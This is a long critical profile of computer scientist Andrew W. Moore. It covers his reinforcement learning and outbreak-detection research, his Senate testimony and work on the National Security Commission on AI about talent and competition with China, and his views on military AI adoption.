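# Andrew W. Moore on AI, National Security and US Technological Competitiveness

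## Moore's career and machine learning research

Andrew W. Moore is a computer scientist who specializes in machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. He was a professor and later a dean at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) in Pittsburgh, and he twice left for Google. In April 2023 he became the first AI adviser to US Central Command (CENTCOM), the military headquarters responsible for the Middle East and nearby regions. He now runs Lovelace, a Pittsburgh company that sells AI for defense and other high-stakes work.

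CENTCOM hired Moore largely for help with its data. In CENTCOM's *U.S. Central Command Hires Former Google AI Cloud Director Dr. Andrew Moore* (2023), Schuyler Moore, the command's chief technology officer, described a push to collect, organize and use data more efficiently, and General Michael Kurilla, its commander, called Moore's expertise "unmatched." A press release is not an impartial source, but Moore's experience did suit the job. He had spent his research career on programs that find patterns in large amounts of data or learn to act from limited experience, and at Google he had managed the engineers who put such programs to use. In an interview for Defense One's *CENTCOM Hires AI Guru from Google*, he recalled discussing with Kurilla how new pattern-finding techniques from Silicon Valley and the universities might reveal things in the command's data that nobody had noticed.

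### Career

Moore received his doctorate from the University of Cambridge in 1991, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Moore Steps Down as Dean of CMU’s School of Computer Science*. He then did two years of postdoctoral research, partly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and joined CMU in 1993 as an assistant professor of computer science and robotics. CENTCOM's release dates the doctorate to 2001, which is almost certainly an error, since Moore had been on the CMU faculty for eight years by then.

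At Carnegie Mellon, Moore co-directed the Auton Lab, which had 30 students, programmers and faculty members by the end of 2005. Its early work helped manufacturers run their plants more productively. In December 2005, Carnegie Mellon Today's *Carnegie Mellon Professor Chosen To Head Google Engineering Office in Pittsburgh* reported that the lab's later projects ranged from searching for distant asteroids to detecting bioterrorism from sales of over-the-counter medicines.

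Google opened its Pittsburgh office on CMU's campus in 2006 to be near the university's engineers, and Moore ran it until 2014. The office grew to hundreds of employees. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Google VP Named Dean of Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science*, Moore led engineering work on AdWords (Google's system for selling advertisements), Shopping, Search, and internal infrastructure and tools. A conference biography, SXSW's *Andrew Moore*, credits the office with the machine learning behind many of Google's advertising and e-commerce systems. Moore was also the vice president responsible for Google Shopping, with a team in California, Pittsburgh, Toronto and Zurich.

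Moore returned to CMU in August 2014 as dean of the School of Computer Science and left in late 2018. He then headed AI at Google Cloud, the division that sells computing and software to other organizations. Its products under him included Vertex AI, a platform for customers to build their own models, and a tool for detecting money laundering. During those years he also sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018. He left Google in January 2023, and CENTCOM announced his appointment on April 19. Lovelace has roughly 20 engineers and scientists, according to the Pittsburgh Technology Council's *Love Lace*, whereas Moore had previously managed thousands of people.

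### Reinforcement learning and prioritized sweeping

Moore became known for his work in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. *Reinforcement Learning*, his 1996 survey with Kaelbling and Littman, describes the basic setting. At each step the program is in some state, such as a position in a maze. It chooses an action, receives a reward (often zero) and moves to a new state. Nobody tells it which action would have been best in the long run, so most methods estimate a value for each state. This value is the total reward the program can expect from that state on, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor, such as 0.9, for every step of delay.

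In the early 1990s, reinforcement learning researchers had to choose between methods that used data inefficiently and methods that needed too much computation. Q-learning, then the most popular method, adjusts one estimate after each real step and then discards the step. This takes almost no computation, but the program may need hundreds of thousands of steps to find the best route through a maze. The classical alternative builds a statistical model of the environment from all the data so far and solves the whole model again after each observation. It uses the data very well but is far too slow for large problems. *Prioritized Sweeping* (Moore and Atkeson, 1993) also builds a model, but after each observation it updates only the states whose values probably need to change, starting with those that could change the most.

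1. The program counts what happened each time it took an action in a state. From the counts it estimates T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and R(s, a), the expected immediate reward. For each state it also keeps a list of predecessors, the states from which some action can lead there.
2. After every real step, the state that the program has just left goes to the top of a queue.
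3. The program takes the top state off the queue and recomputes its value from the model: V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)], where γ is the discount factor and the sum runs over possible next states.
4. It notes the size of the change, Δ. Each predecessor then gets a priority equal to Δ times the probability of moving from that predecessor to the updated state, unless it already has a higher one.
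5. It goes on taking states from the queue until the queue is empty or the computing allowance for that step runs out. Then it acts again.

A chain of three states shows the saving. Suppose that A always leads to B, B to C, and C to a goal worth 1, that the discount factor is 0.9, and that all values start at zero. When the program first steps from C into the goal, C's value rises from 0 to 1. B's priority is that change times the probability of reaching C from B, or 1 × 1 = 1, so the program updates B next. B's value becomes 0.9, which gives A a priority of 0.9, and A's value becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. All three values are now correct after three updates. A program that sweeps repeatedly through the states in the order A, B, C gets C right on its first pass, B on its second and A on its third, which takes nine updates in three full passes, although the last two change nothing. If B reached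 C on only half its attempts, its priority would be 0.5, and the program would first update any state with a higher priority.

*Memory-based Reinforcement Learning*, a shorter conference paper by Moore and Atkeson on the same algorithm, prioritized sweeping, tests it on finding the shortest path for a rod that slides and turns through a maze. They divided the rod's positions and angles into 15,000 states, some of them unreachable. Prioritized sweeping settled on a solution after 14,000 experiences and 330 seconds. The main competing method was Richard Sutton's Dyna, which also learns a model but picks the states to update at random. With the same 100 updates per experience, and with optimistic exploration of unknown states, Dyna needed 55,000 experiences and 1,500 seconds. Q-learning had not come a quarter of the way to the goal after 200,000 experiences.

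Moore and Atkeson then allowed both remaining methods 2,000 updates per experience. The number of experiences Dyna needed fell to 21,000, but it took nearly twice as long. The number for prioritized sweeping changed only slightly, to 13,500, and it took no longer, so it had apparently already been learning almost all it could from its data.

The advantage of prioritized sweeping shrinks when the environment is unpredictable. In a maze of 4,528 states, it needed 59,000 observations, against 245,000 for the optimistic version of Dyna. When the experimenters randomly corrupted half of the program's moves, prioritized sweeping needed 200,000 and Dyna 310,000. The method also requires more computation than Q-learning. On a grid of 3,277 states, Kaelbling and colleagues report 28,000 steps of experience for prioritized sweeping, 62,000 for Dyna and 531,000 for Q-learning, but prioritized sweeping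 made about twice as many updates as Q-learning. The extra computation is worthwhile for a robot, because every trial takes time, but not where experience takes no time or effort to collect.

Researchers were still building on the algorithm in 2013, when *Planning by Prioritized Sweeping with Small Backups* described it as a very effective approximation and proposed a kind of update for it that takes less computation. Harvey Mudd College was still teaching it in a 2020 course. A closely related method, prioritized experience replay, came into use in deep reinforcement learning in the mid-2010s. With this method, the program relearns most often from the stored experiences that its estimates predicted worst.

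Michael Littman, Moore's co-author on the survey, told Scallan (2026), in *From teaching machines to teaching people*, that deep neural networks had made hard problems such as the game of Go "more solved in a practical sense" without making them better understood. He called the amount of data such systems need "exhausting." Training works well in mathematics, where a computer can check each proof, but he judged robots that must find their way around a home to be very far behind. Moore and Atkeson were working on the same problem, a shortage of experience, in 1993, but their solution assumes that a computer can list every state in a table, which nobody can do for a living room.

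### From mazes to general data

The 1996 survey introduced machine learning researchers to reinforcement learning as it then stood, from the choice between exploring and exploiting to the problem of acting when part of the state is hidden. It also described failures, including one that Moore had documented with Justin Boyan. When a program estimates a state's value from similar states instead of keeping a table of values, its errors can grow without limit. Sutton later got modified versions of Boyan and Moore's examples to work, and the survey left open when such estimates are safe to use.

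Parti-game was another of Moore's attempts to avoid a table covering every possible state. A robot arm or a jointed "snake" has many continuous dimensions, and cutting each of nine dimensions into ten slices yields a billion cells. Moore and Atkeson (1995), in *The Parti-game Algorithm for Variable Resolution Reinforcement Learning in Multidimensional State-spaces*, began instead with two cells, one for the goal and one for everything else. The program aims for neighboring cells, records where it ends up, and plans as if an opponent will always choose the worst outcome seen so far. When it can't find a route to the goal under that assumption, it halves the cells along the border between the region from which it can reach the goal and the region from which it cannot, so it adds fine detail only where needed. In simulations of up to nine dimensions, it found a good path in fewer than ten trials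 and a few minutes. The method was limited to tasks that had no randomness, a known goal, and a simple controller that could steer toward any point, and that did not require the best path.

Locally weighted learning, which Moore developed with Atkeson and Stefan Schaal, also keeps its past data points. For each prediction, it fits a simple model, such as a straight line, giving more weight to stored points near the case being predicted. New data take effect immediately, without retraining, but every prediction requires a search through the stored data.

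By 2000 the lab's interests had widened from control to data of any kind. K-means, the standard way to sort unlabeled data into groups, requires the user to choose the number of groups beforehand. Pelleg and Moore's *X-Means* (2000) automated the choice. Their program starts with a few clusters, tries splitting each in two, and keeps a split only if it improves the Bayesian information criterion. The criterion is the log-likelihood of the data (how well the clusters fit) minus (p/2) log n, where p is the number of parameters and n the number of data points. In two dimensions each extra cluster adds three parameters, so with 1,000 points the program keeps a split only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than about 10.4.

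X-means has held up well for a method of that age. *On Determining The Number Of Clusters* (Bies, Dabbs and Zou, 2009) compared five ways of choosing the number of clusters on randomly generated data, and X-means and a similar method, G-means, did best in most cases. The data-mining packages Weka and RapidMiner both include X-means, according to their documentation pages (*XMeans* and *X-Means*), though Weka's version stops at four clusters unless the user raises the limit. Inclusion in these packages is little evidence of how many people use the method.

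Moore probably reached more people through teaching material than through any algorithm. He put slide tutorials on data mining online, and they had more than a million downloads according to CENTCOM's release, which gives no source for the figure. One surviving set, *Detection Algorithms for Biosurveillance* (Hogan, Moore and colleagues, 2003), covers biosurveillance, the subject of the lab's best-documented applied project.

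### Detecting disease outbreaks

That project belongs to anomaly detection, the search for events in data that differ from the normal pattern, such as an outbreak, a fraud or a network intrusion. Ordinary methods look for single odd records. Wong, Moore and colleagues (2003) point out in *WSARE* that in a hospital database, such methods find the patient who accidentally shot his own ear, an unusual case that is of no use to a health department. In an outbreak, the individual patients look ordinary, but too many of them share something, such as being children from one neighborhood with diarrhea. The lab's algorithm, What's Strange About Recent Events (WSARE), looks for such groups without knowing in advance which disease to expect.

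Wong, Moore and colleagues (2005) describe the full method in *What's Strange About Recent Events (WSARE)*. The program compares the last day's emergency department records with a baseline of past records. For every simple description of a patient, such as "lives in the northwest," it tests whether the share of matching patients has changed. It then adds a second condition to the best description if that helps. In one example, 6 of 46 recent patients came from the northwest, compared with 496 of 10,000 in the baseline. A standard statistical test puts the probability of such a difference arising by chance at about 2.6 percent.

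The 2.6 percent result may be due to chance, because a program that tries a thousand descriptions will nearly always find one that looks as good, even in random data. To check for this, WSARE shuffles the dates among the recent and baseline records, which removes any real link between date and illness, and repeats the entire search. It does this up to 1,000 times. If the best pattern in the shuffled data often scores as well as the original one, the original is probably due to chance. Running the program over many days creates the same problem, since some days will look strange by luck, so the researchers added a procedure that limits the expected share of false alarms among all the alarms raised.

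The baseline was hard to choose because anthrax at first resembles influenza. A baseline from outside the flu season produces false anthrax alarms every winter, while one from the height of last year's flu could hide a real attack. An earlier version of WSARE used records from the same weekday five to eight weeks before. Version 3.0 learns from all earlier records how patients' characteristics vary with season, weekday and flu level, and generates a baseline of 10,000 artificial records typical of a day like the present one.

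In 100 simulated data sets with a hidden anthrax release, version 3.0 raised the alarm within one to two days, with one false alarm a month. The best possible score was one day. Methods that only counted daily visits, or daily visits for breathing problems, took longer. These results deserve some caution because the researchers built the simulated city by hand, did not intend it as a realistic model of an epidemic, and left out releases that never produced more than eight reported cases in a day.

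On a full year of real emergency records from a large US city, version 3.0 flagged seven patterns. Three were probably clerical errors, including a sudden increase in patients listed as over 100 years old, and one was uninteresting. After reading the patients' written complaints, the researchers judged that the other three looked like influenza. The earlier version produced 64 alarms on the same records, most of them because new hospitals had started sending data.

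The best evidence comes from an outside test by the Israel Center for Disease Control, which ran version 3.0 of the program on clinic records from May and June 2004, when influenza B had broken out at an elementary school. The program reported seven patterns. Two correctly described the outbreak as viral symptoms among children aged 6 to 14 in one area, and the program found them on the second day. However, the test covered a single outbreak that the center already knew about, and someone would still have had to review the other five patterns.

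## Talent and the competition with China

Moore testified to a US Senate subcommittee on November 30, 2016, at a hearing titled "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence." According to the Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”*, Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the hearing, thought it was the first Congress had held on AI. The other witnesses were Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Cruz and other senators worried that China or Russia might overtake the United States. Brockman asked for more basic research and more public contests to measure progress. Moore mentioned his work for emergency rooms, but he spoke mainly about the supply of people who can do such work, and said the workforce was the problem keeping him up at night.

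### Moore's argument in 2016

In his *Testimony Submitted to the U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation* (2016), Moore argued that the United States was already in "an international war for talent." A computer science graduate with expert-level AI training, he wrote, adds $5 million to $10 million to a company's bottom line. Such people are rare because they need unusual ability in mathematics and large-scale software, and must then complete intense training in many subjects, from advanced probability to security and ethics. The United States was not leading in the rate at which it produced them, and companies were hiring away the university professors who train them. Moore also believed that most new ideas in AI came from universities, so a country that lost its professors would lose both its future experts and much of its research.

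The dollar figure comes from Moore's experience at a technology company. He did not explain how he calculated it, or whether it covered one year or a whole career. It is plausible for a company like Google, where a small improvement in choosing advertisements affects an enormous number of sales. It is a poor guide to what an expert is worth to a hospital or an army, or to what the next ten thousand graduates would add once companies had filled their most profitable jobs. It does help explain why government agencies could not match the salaries that internet companies offered, a problem Route Fifty reported from the hearing.

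Moore gave the senators no figures for the claim that the United States trained too few experts, but he looked for some later. In April 2019, as a member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), he asked its staff for yearly counts of people starting undergraduate degrees, doctorates and faculty careers in computing, broken down by gender and by whether they were American or foreign. Two weeks later the staff sent him an analysis of 14 years of survey data, which he called "excellent." His request is among the emails that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, obtained from the commission and published (EPIC 2020).

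To keep professors in universities, Moore suggested multiyear "star grants" for the top 100 researchers, an idea he took from other countries. He asked for more fellowships in AI, and for research awards long enough to support students through graduate school. He wanted talented foreigners to keep coming to the United States to study, work and start companies. *U.S. Needs To Train More AI Experts To Stave Off Global Competitors* (Spice, 2016) reports that he also told the senators the country should prepare a million high school students for the AI industry and retrain technologists whose knowledge was out of date.

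These measures address two different shortages. By Moore's description, few of the million students could become the experts that companies were competing to hire. Most would fill ordinary technical jobs, which were much more numerous. Grants to 100 leading researchers would do little directly to fill those jobs.

Another proposal was an Open Knowledge Network, which agencies, universities and companies had been discussing. It would be a public store of facts and raw data that computers could read, and would aim to cover every known concept in science, business, medicine and human affairs. Moore compared the situation to the early 1980s, when separate proprietary networks kept software from spreading until the internet connected them. He thought "a relatively limited investment" would be enough, but named no sum. Companies own most of the large commercial data sets, and the network would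 also have reduced this advantage over universities.

### Uber and the professors

In early 2015 Uber announced a research partnership with CMU and hired four of its professors and 36 of its researchers and technicians to develop self-driving cars. They came from CMU's National Robotics Engineering Center, which had more than 100 staff. Counts of the hires vary. Fortune (2015) cites a Wall Street Journal report of six principal investigators and 34 engineers, while Futurism's *Uber gutted Carnegie Mellon’s top robotics lab to build self-driving cars* gives about 50 people, a third of the center's staff.

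The center suffered more than the university first admitted. Its projects brought in an average of $27 million a year in fiscal years 2011 to 2015, according to *One Year After Announcing Pact, the Uber-Carnegie Mellon Partnership Is Stalled* (2016), a Reuters story in Fortune. They were projected to bring in $14 million the following year and $17 million after that. Higher Ed Dive reported that the center also lost its director and had to raise salaries to keep its remaining staff. More than a year after announcing their partnership, Uber and CMU had not worked together on any project. Uber gave $5.5 million, which paid for a faculty chair and three fellowships, according to Walters (2015) in *Carnegie Mellon Receives $5.5M Gift from Uber for Professorship and Graduate Fellowships*.

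Moore played down the damage. In 2015 he told the Journal of "a tough period of three weeks," a remark that TribLIVE's *Carnegie Mellon not worried as Uber hires away 40 from robotics center* repeated. In March 2016 he told Reuters, "I'm very happy how this all ended out." A month later he told StrictlyVC, in the interview *It's Not Just Uber* (2016), that the public perception of a mass departure "is what really hurts" and that the school had hired 17 new faculty members in the past year.

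That August, Moore made the general case in *It's not corporate poaching, it's a free market for brilliant people*, published in The Conversation. He wrote that five to 15 of the school's faculty members take leave for industry each year and that many return, as he had. He argued that society gains when researchers turn publicly funded ideas into products, and that the university's finances roughly balance because it loses their grants but no longer pays their salaries. Colleagues had finished the center's remaining work, and CMU had hired 27 new robotics and computer science professors in the year of the Uber departures.

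Three months after that article, Moore warned the Senate that the supply of American AI experts could dry up if professors kept leaving. The two positions are compatible only if most of those who leave eventually come back. He recommended policies to help professors move back and forth, but gave no figures for how many return. He told StrictlyVC that "most" come back and wrote in The Conversation only that "many" do.

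The Uber case is inconclusive. CMU had the country's top-ranked computer science school, so it could attract replacements more easily than most. Any professors it hired from other American universities added nothing to the national supply. On the other hand, nine-tenths of the people Uber took were not professors, and the hiring hurt a center for applied projects far more than it hurt teaching. CMU computer scientist Claire Le Goues (2015) wrote in *Industry vs. Academia, or, the Grey Lady Misses the Point* that individual professors leaving "isn't really the problem." She was more concerned about students, who had little reason to spend a summer on research at $15 an hour when companies wanted them. If she was right, fellowships would do more for the supply of professors than star grants.

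### Training more experts at CMU

As dean, Moore could act on his argument about training. In 2017 he started CMU AI, an initiative to bring together the school's work on AI, and directed it with four senior colleagues. Carnegie Mellon University said the initiative included more than 100 faculty members in seven departments at its launch. By the next spring the university counted almost 200, in areas ranging from art to public policy.

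In the fall of 2018, the school also opened the first undergraduate degree in AI at an American university. *Carnegie Mellon Launches Undergraduate Degree in Artificial Intelligence* (Spice, 2018) describes a program with the same grounding in mathematics and computer science as the computer science degree, additional courses in subjects such as machine learning, and a strong emphasis on ethics. The school limited the program to 100 students at a time, or about 30 to 35 new students a year, and 18 joined at the start. *CMU’s AI Undergraduate Program Will Confer Its First Degrees* (Spice, 2020) reports that by May 2020 the program had 96 students and was about to graduate its first two. One went to a company that makes delivery robots, and the other founded a business that applies AI to restaurants.

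Thirty-five students a year is far fewer than a million, but other universities copied the idea. eWeek's *AI Degree Programs Surge Nationwide, Data Shows* counted 193 bachelor's and 310 master's programs in AI in the United States in 2025. CMU can take credit for going first, though demand from students and employers would probably have produced such degrees anyway. Moore, who as dean had worried about professors leaving for industry, had left for Google Cloud by the time the first class graduated.

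### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress told NSCAI to consider how the United States could advance AI to meet its "national security and defense needs." The commission had 15 members. Members of Congress chose 12, the Commerce Department chose one and the Pentagon chose two. According to NSCAI, James Mattis, then secretary of defense, chose Moore. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. Horvitz and Chien, who had testified beside Moore in 2016, were also members, as were Safra Catz of Oracle and Andy Jassy of Amazon.

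Moore led the working group on keeping America's lead in AI research. Its other two members were Schmidt and Horvitz, according to a status report that EPIC (2020) obtained. Its first meeting, in May 2019, covered research trends in the United States, China and Europe, an academic plan for the next 20 years of AI research, and the Defense Department's spending on AI.

The commission's 15 members jointly reached conclusions close to Moore's. Their final report, published in March 2021, warned that China could overtake the United States as the world leader in AI within a decade. It called the shortage of skilled people the government's most conspicuous AI deficit and recommended green cards for foreign students who earn doctorates in science and technology at American universities. An earlier set of 35 recommendations included an accredited university to train AI talent, according to VentureBeat's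 *Tech execs urge Washington to accelerate AI adoption for national security* (2020).

Congress acted on part of this advice. NSCAI counted 19 of its recommendations in the defense legislation of December 2020. NSCAI's proposal to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-defense AI made less progress. *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, still asked Congress to reach that level as soon as possible.

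Critics objected that the commissioners were advising the government to buy what their own companies sold. In WIRED's *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech* (2021), Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute called NSCAI "an extraordinarily conflicted quasi-government body." She was a committed opponent who had helped organize protests at Google against its work on military drone footage, but the interests did overlap. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle compete for Pentagon contracts, and the commission recommended that the Pentagon build an AI platform on services from approved cloud companies and use more commercial AI.

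Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, replied that most commissioners did not come from the technology industry and that lawmakers and agencies had appointed them. He added that the commission had consulted hundreds of companies and academics as well as foreign allies. His reply is accurate for the full commission but weaker for Moore's working group, whose three members all had close ties to Google or Microsoft. When WIRED asked the companies about conflicts of interest, most avoided the question. Moore said he was honored to serve and hoped the work would "strengthen American AI leadership and grow a more robust AI workforce."

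Schmidt attracted the most scrutiny. In an investigation republished by Newsio, CNBC reported that five months after his appointment he invested in Beacon, a start-up that uses AI to manage freight. CNBC found no sign that he had broken any ethics rule, and his spokesperson said that Pentagon lawyers had reviewed his disclosures. In a letter about Schmidt's role on defense advisory boards, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022) reminded the secretary of defense that he was responsible for having such advisers' interests checked.

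The government released the commissioners' ethics forms only because of a lawsuit, and it blacked out the details, so the public could not check them. In its first year, NSCAI held its full meetings and dozens of working group meetings in private, and received more than 100 briefings. EPIC sued in September 2019 for the commission's records and for access to its meetings. The commission argued that it was not an "agency" under the Freedom of Information Act. That December, Judge Trevor McFadden wrote that "Congress could have hardly been clearer" and ruled that the commission was an agency under the act.

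The commission then argued that, as an agency, it could not also be an advisory committee that had to meet in public. McFadden rejected this too in June 2020. He compared the commission to Janus, the Roman god with two faces, because one law made it release past records and the other made it open its future meetings (Levine, 2020, *Increasing Transparency at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*). The two sides settled in July 2021 (EPIC, 2021). By then the commission had approved its final report in public, but its working groups had done much of their early work in private.

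### "We are losing ground"

On May 3, 2022, Senator Joe Manchin asked Moore, then at Google, where the United States ranked in AI. Moore answered, "We are ahead. We are losing ground." The witnesses broadly agreed, according to the transcript of the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Artificial Intelligence Applications to Operations in Cyberspace* (2022). Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University said the United States led in innovation but China was gaining. Horvitz said American science led, but advances now spread around the world "like lightning."

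Moore's main worry had changed since 2016. He told Manchin he was most concerned about "our structures," because organizations must change how they work before they can use automation on a large scale. He had also become less concerned with rare experts. When Senator Mike Rounds asked how American universities could match China's output of graduates, Moore replied that it was in nobody's interest for only about 100 new PhDs a year to have these skills. He said cloud companies were making AI tools easier to learn so that many more people could use them in their jobs. Google sold such tools, which gave him a commercial reason to say so, but Lohn also thought the field was getting easier to enter.

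Later data support both parts of his answer to Manchin. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* compared the best American and Chinese models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The American lead fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Such votes are a poor measure of how well models do difficult work, and other comparisons show a clearer American lead. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

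The United States has also lost part of its advantage in AI talent. The think tank MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker* covers researchers with papers at a leading AI conference. Of those it placed in the top fifth, 59 percent worked in the United States in 2019 and 42 percent in 2022, while China's share rose from 11 to 28 percent. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) found that more than half of the researchers behind the main papers of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had never left China to study or work. Moore was right that the United States benefits from attracting foreign talent, but open borders do not bring in researchers who see no need to move.

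Moore's belief that AI innovation comes mainly from universities is now outdated. According to the AI Index, companies produced nearly 90 percent of the notable models of 2024, although universities still led in highly cited research. One reason for companies' lead in models is the cost of computing. Horvitz told the senators in 2022 that perhaps two places in the United States and a couple in China could run the largest models of the day, and he was particularly worried about academic researchers.

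The National AI Research Resource was meant to give university researchers shared access to computing power and data. Moore served on the task force that designed it. The task force's plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), called for $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation started a much smaller pilot in January 2024, with contributions from other agencies and from companies, including Google. The pilot gave academics access to more computing power, but far less than companies were building for themselves.

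### Objections to the idea of a race

Some critics think that talk of a race with China is harmful regardless of who is ahead. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, argue that it encourages developers to cut corners on safety, makes cooperation between rivals harder, and could contribute to a real conflict. Ben Winters, a lawyer at EPIC, complained to WIRED that NSCAI's recommendations mostly amounted to pushing AI adoption "so we don't lose to China," and that the commission had proposed no comprehensive privacy law and no concrete rights for people harmed by AI.

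NSCAI answered that rivals would use AI against the United States whatever Americans called the competition, and that people could not react fast enough to defend against it on their own. Bajraktari added that the United States differed from China in how it used the technology. NSCAI's argument is a good reason to build defenses, but it does not show that developers must hurry past safety tests or that Congress must delay a privacy law.

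Most of what Moore proposed is compatible with the critics' concerns. Teaching mathematics, paying for doctorates and sharing computing power do not require anyone to release an unsafe system. In his 2016 testimony, he also asked for research on the safety and dependability of AI. But he did use the rivalry to argue about regulation, telling the Senate that American inventions would probably take root abroad without progress on new rules that "advance AI."

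## Getting AI into use in defense

Moore told senators in 2022 that "our structures" worried him most, meaning those of government. Companies, he said, were quite good at reorganizing themselves around automation. He argues that the Pentagon can already get capable algorithms but struggles to use them because it keeps its data in separate stores, relies on contractors to change its software, and adds new tools to old routines. Another possible explanation is that the AI has often not been good enough, and CENTCOM's own experience gives that some support.

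### The AI stack

In his 2016 Senate testimony, Moore described the parts of an AI system with a diagram called the "AI stack," in which each layer builds on those below. He mentioned choosing which cargo US Customs should inspect as one use for it. Deciding which ships near Iran to search for smuggled weapons is a similar military task that illustrates what each layer does. CENTCOM officials described a plan for this to Fox News in 2023.

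1. Devices and hardware supply computing power and storage. Here they would include the cameras on unmanned boats.
2. The data science kernel is the software that handles very large amounts of data. It brings together ship positions, cargo lists, ownership records and images so that other programs can search them.
3. Machine learning finds patterns, such as the routes that tankers normally take, and recognizes a ship in a picture.
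4. Modeling uses those patterns to predict how the whole system behaves. A detour may be suspicious in calm weather and normal in a storm.
5. Decision support assembles the facts about each ship, compares the possible actions and gives the officer a ranked list.
6. Applications are of two types. An autonomous system makes low-level decisions by itself, often because no human could act in time, while a cognitive assistant works hand in hand with a person. The ship search needs an assistant, because an officer decides which ships to board.

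A better algorithm in the third layer will not find the weapons if the Navy cannot search the database that holds the cargo lists. The diagram has no layer for the people who decide who may see the data and who acts on the result, although Moore emphasized them much more six years later.

In 2016, Moore discussed one example at length, a CMU project led by Rita Singh that profiled people from their voices. Her team analyzed hoax Mayday calls for Coast Guard investigators and described the callers, their locations and their equipment. Moore said the descriptions were accurate enough to help the investigations significantly, but he gave no error rates, which readers would need to judge how well someone's appearance can be inferred from a radio call.

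### Moore's advice to the Senate in 2022

The May 2022 hearing was about cyberspace, where attacks happen too fast for people to monitor without help. Moore (2022), in *Statement of Dr. Andrew Moore*, described how AI could help against several threats. For known attacks, software checks for signs that defenders have seen before, such as a computer contacting a known malicious website. Finding a new attack, which matches no record, requires anomaly detection, a method Moore's lab had used on disease outbreaks. Insiders already have passwords, so the software checks for strange behavior by authorized users.

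Senator Manchin had opened the hearing with the usual problem of such systems: they raise more false alarms than analysts can investigate. A program that examines 10 million events a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000 will raise 1,000 false alarms a day, even if only one event is a real attack. Horvitz expected more training data to reduce the errors. Moore talked more about staff. If an AI system identifies 27 new threats, he said, people inside the department must rank and fix them quickly. He did not expect automation to reduce the number of cyber specialists the military needed. In the hearing he imagined one person doing the work of 10,000, but his written statement described 5,000 people doing the work of 50,000, which is only a tenfold gain. The two figures are so far apart that neither appears to be a measurement.

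His second subject was data silos, stores of data that other parts of an organization cannot readily search or combine with their own. He told the Senate Armed Services Committee that in a crisis, nobody should have to call another office to ask what its sensors show. In a hypothetical example he gave, one database tracks shipping containers around the world, another lists their contents, and a third records the materials in each product. Nothing looks unusual in any single database, but combining them reveals that products containing a particular metal alloy are all heading for the same country through different ports.

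Joining the databases is harder than it sounds in the example, since they may describe the same container or product in different ways. It also creates a security risk. Moore argued that software can now search data where they are stored, which avoids the risk of copying them, but an insider with access to the combined system could still learn far more than one with access to a single database. The Pentagon would have to decide who may ask which questions, the kind of organizational problem that had produced many of the silos.

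Moore also wanted service members to build and change AI tools themselves. At Google, he wrote, engineers must have a patch in place well within 24 hours of discovering a threat and a permanent fix within two weeks, followed by a written review of what went wrong. He wanted the military to be able to gather a team within an hour and have a working defense in less than a day. His "nightmare" was that the government would instead start a procurement process to find a contractor.

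Google is a favorable case for comparison because it controls its network and keeps its machines fairly uniform. Moore acknowledged that American organizations still run systems from 20, 30 or 40 years ago. Lohn pointed out that a patch often exists before anyone announces the weakness it repairs, and that the delay comes afterward, when organizations hesitate to install something that might break their systems. This supports Moore's view that algorithms are not the main obstacle, and it means that having teams who can write a fix in a day will not be enough.

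Moore's favorite success was a Navy project to find rust. Drones photograph ships' hulls, Google's software checks the images for corrosion, and a Navy analyst reviews what it finds and schedules repairs. Moore reported confidence scores above 90 percent, very few false positives, and savings of thousands of hours a year. A confidence score is the software's own estimate that it is right, not a measure of its accuracy, and Moore did not report how much corrosion the software missed. The project still illustrates his argument because the alert goes to someone whose job is to act on it.

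When Senator Rounds asked the witnesses to grade the Pentagon's use of AI, Horvitz gave most of the country "a D, maybe a C minus" and praised the department's efforts to catch up. Lohn would not have gone as low as a D. Moore gave no grade but praised the people in the military willing to try new things. He said he worried about "just lots of talk" and warned that "you cannot just magic AI on top of existing systems." He said the department had to change its operations and asked senators to support its new chief digital and AI officer, Craig Martell. Martell came from the ride-hailing company Lyft and admitted that he did not yet know "what levers to pull," according to Breaking Defense's *Google exec pushes lawmakers to support Pentagon’s AI efforts*.

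Moore was therefore asking for both a strong central office and units that build their own tools. The two can work together if the office provides shared data and secure software and lets the units build on them. But an office with the power to make military commands share data can also delay their work by requiring its approval, and Moore did not tell the senators how to prevent that.

### Maven and Central Command

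Moore's example of local control was Project Maven, the Pentagon's program to find objects of interest in drone footage. In 2023 he told Defense One that he had done some work on it, and he called it "a dramatic step forward" because it put power in the hands of people close to the mission. The Google employees who had protested against Maven objected to the mission itself. Moore's reasoning came partly from his work on money laundering, where criminals quickly got around each new method of detection. He expected the same in the Middle East, so he wanted users to be able to fix their tools within hours instead of waiting three months for a vendor.

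The Army activated its AI Task Force at Carnegie Mellon, Moore's former university, in February 2019. Moore had already left, so any part he played would have been in the planning during his last months as dean.

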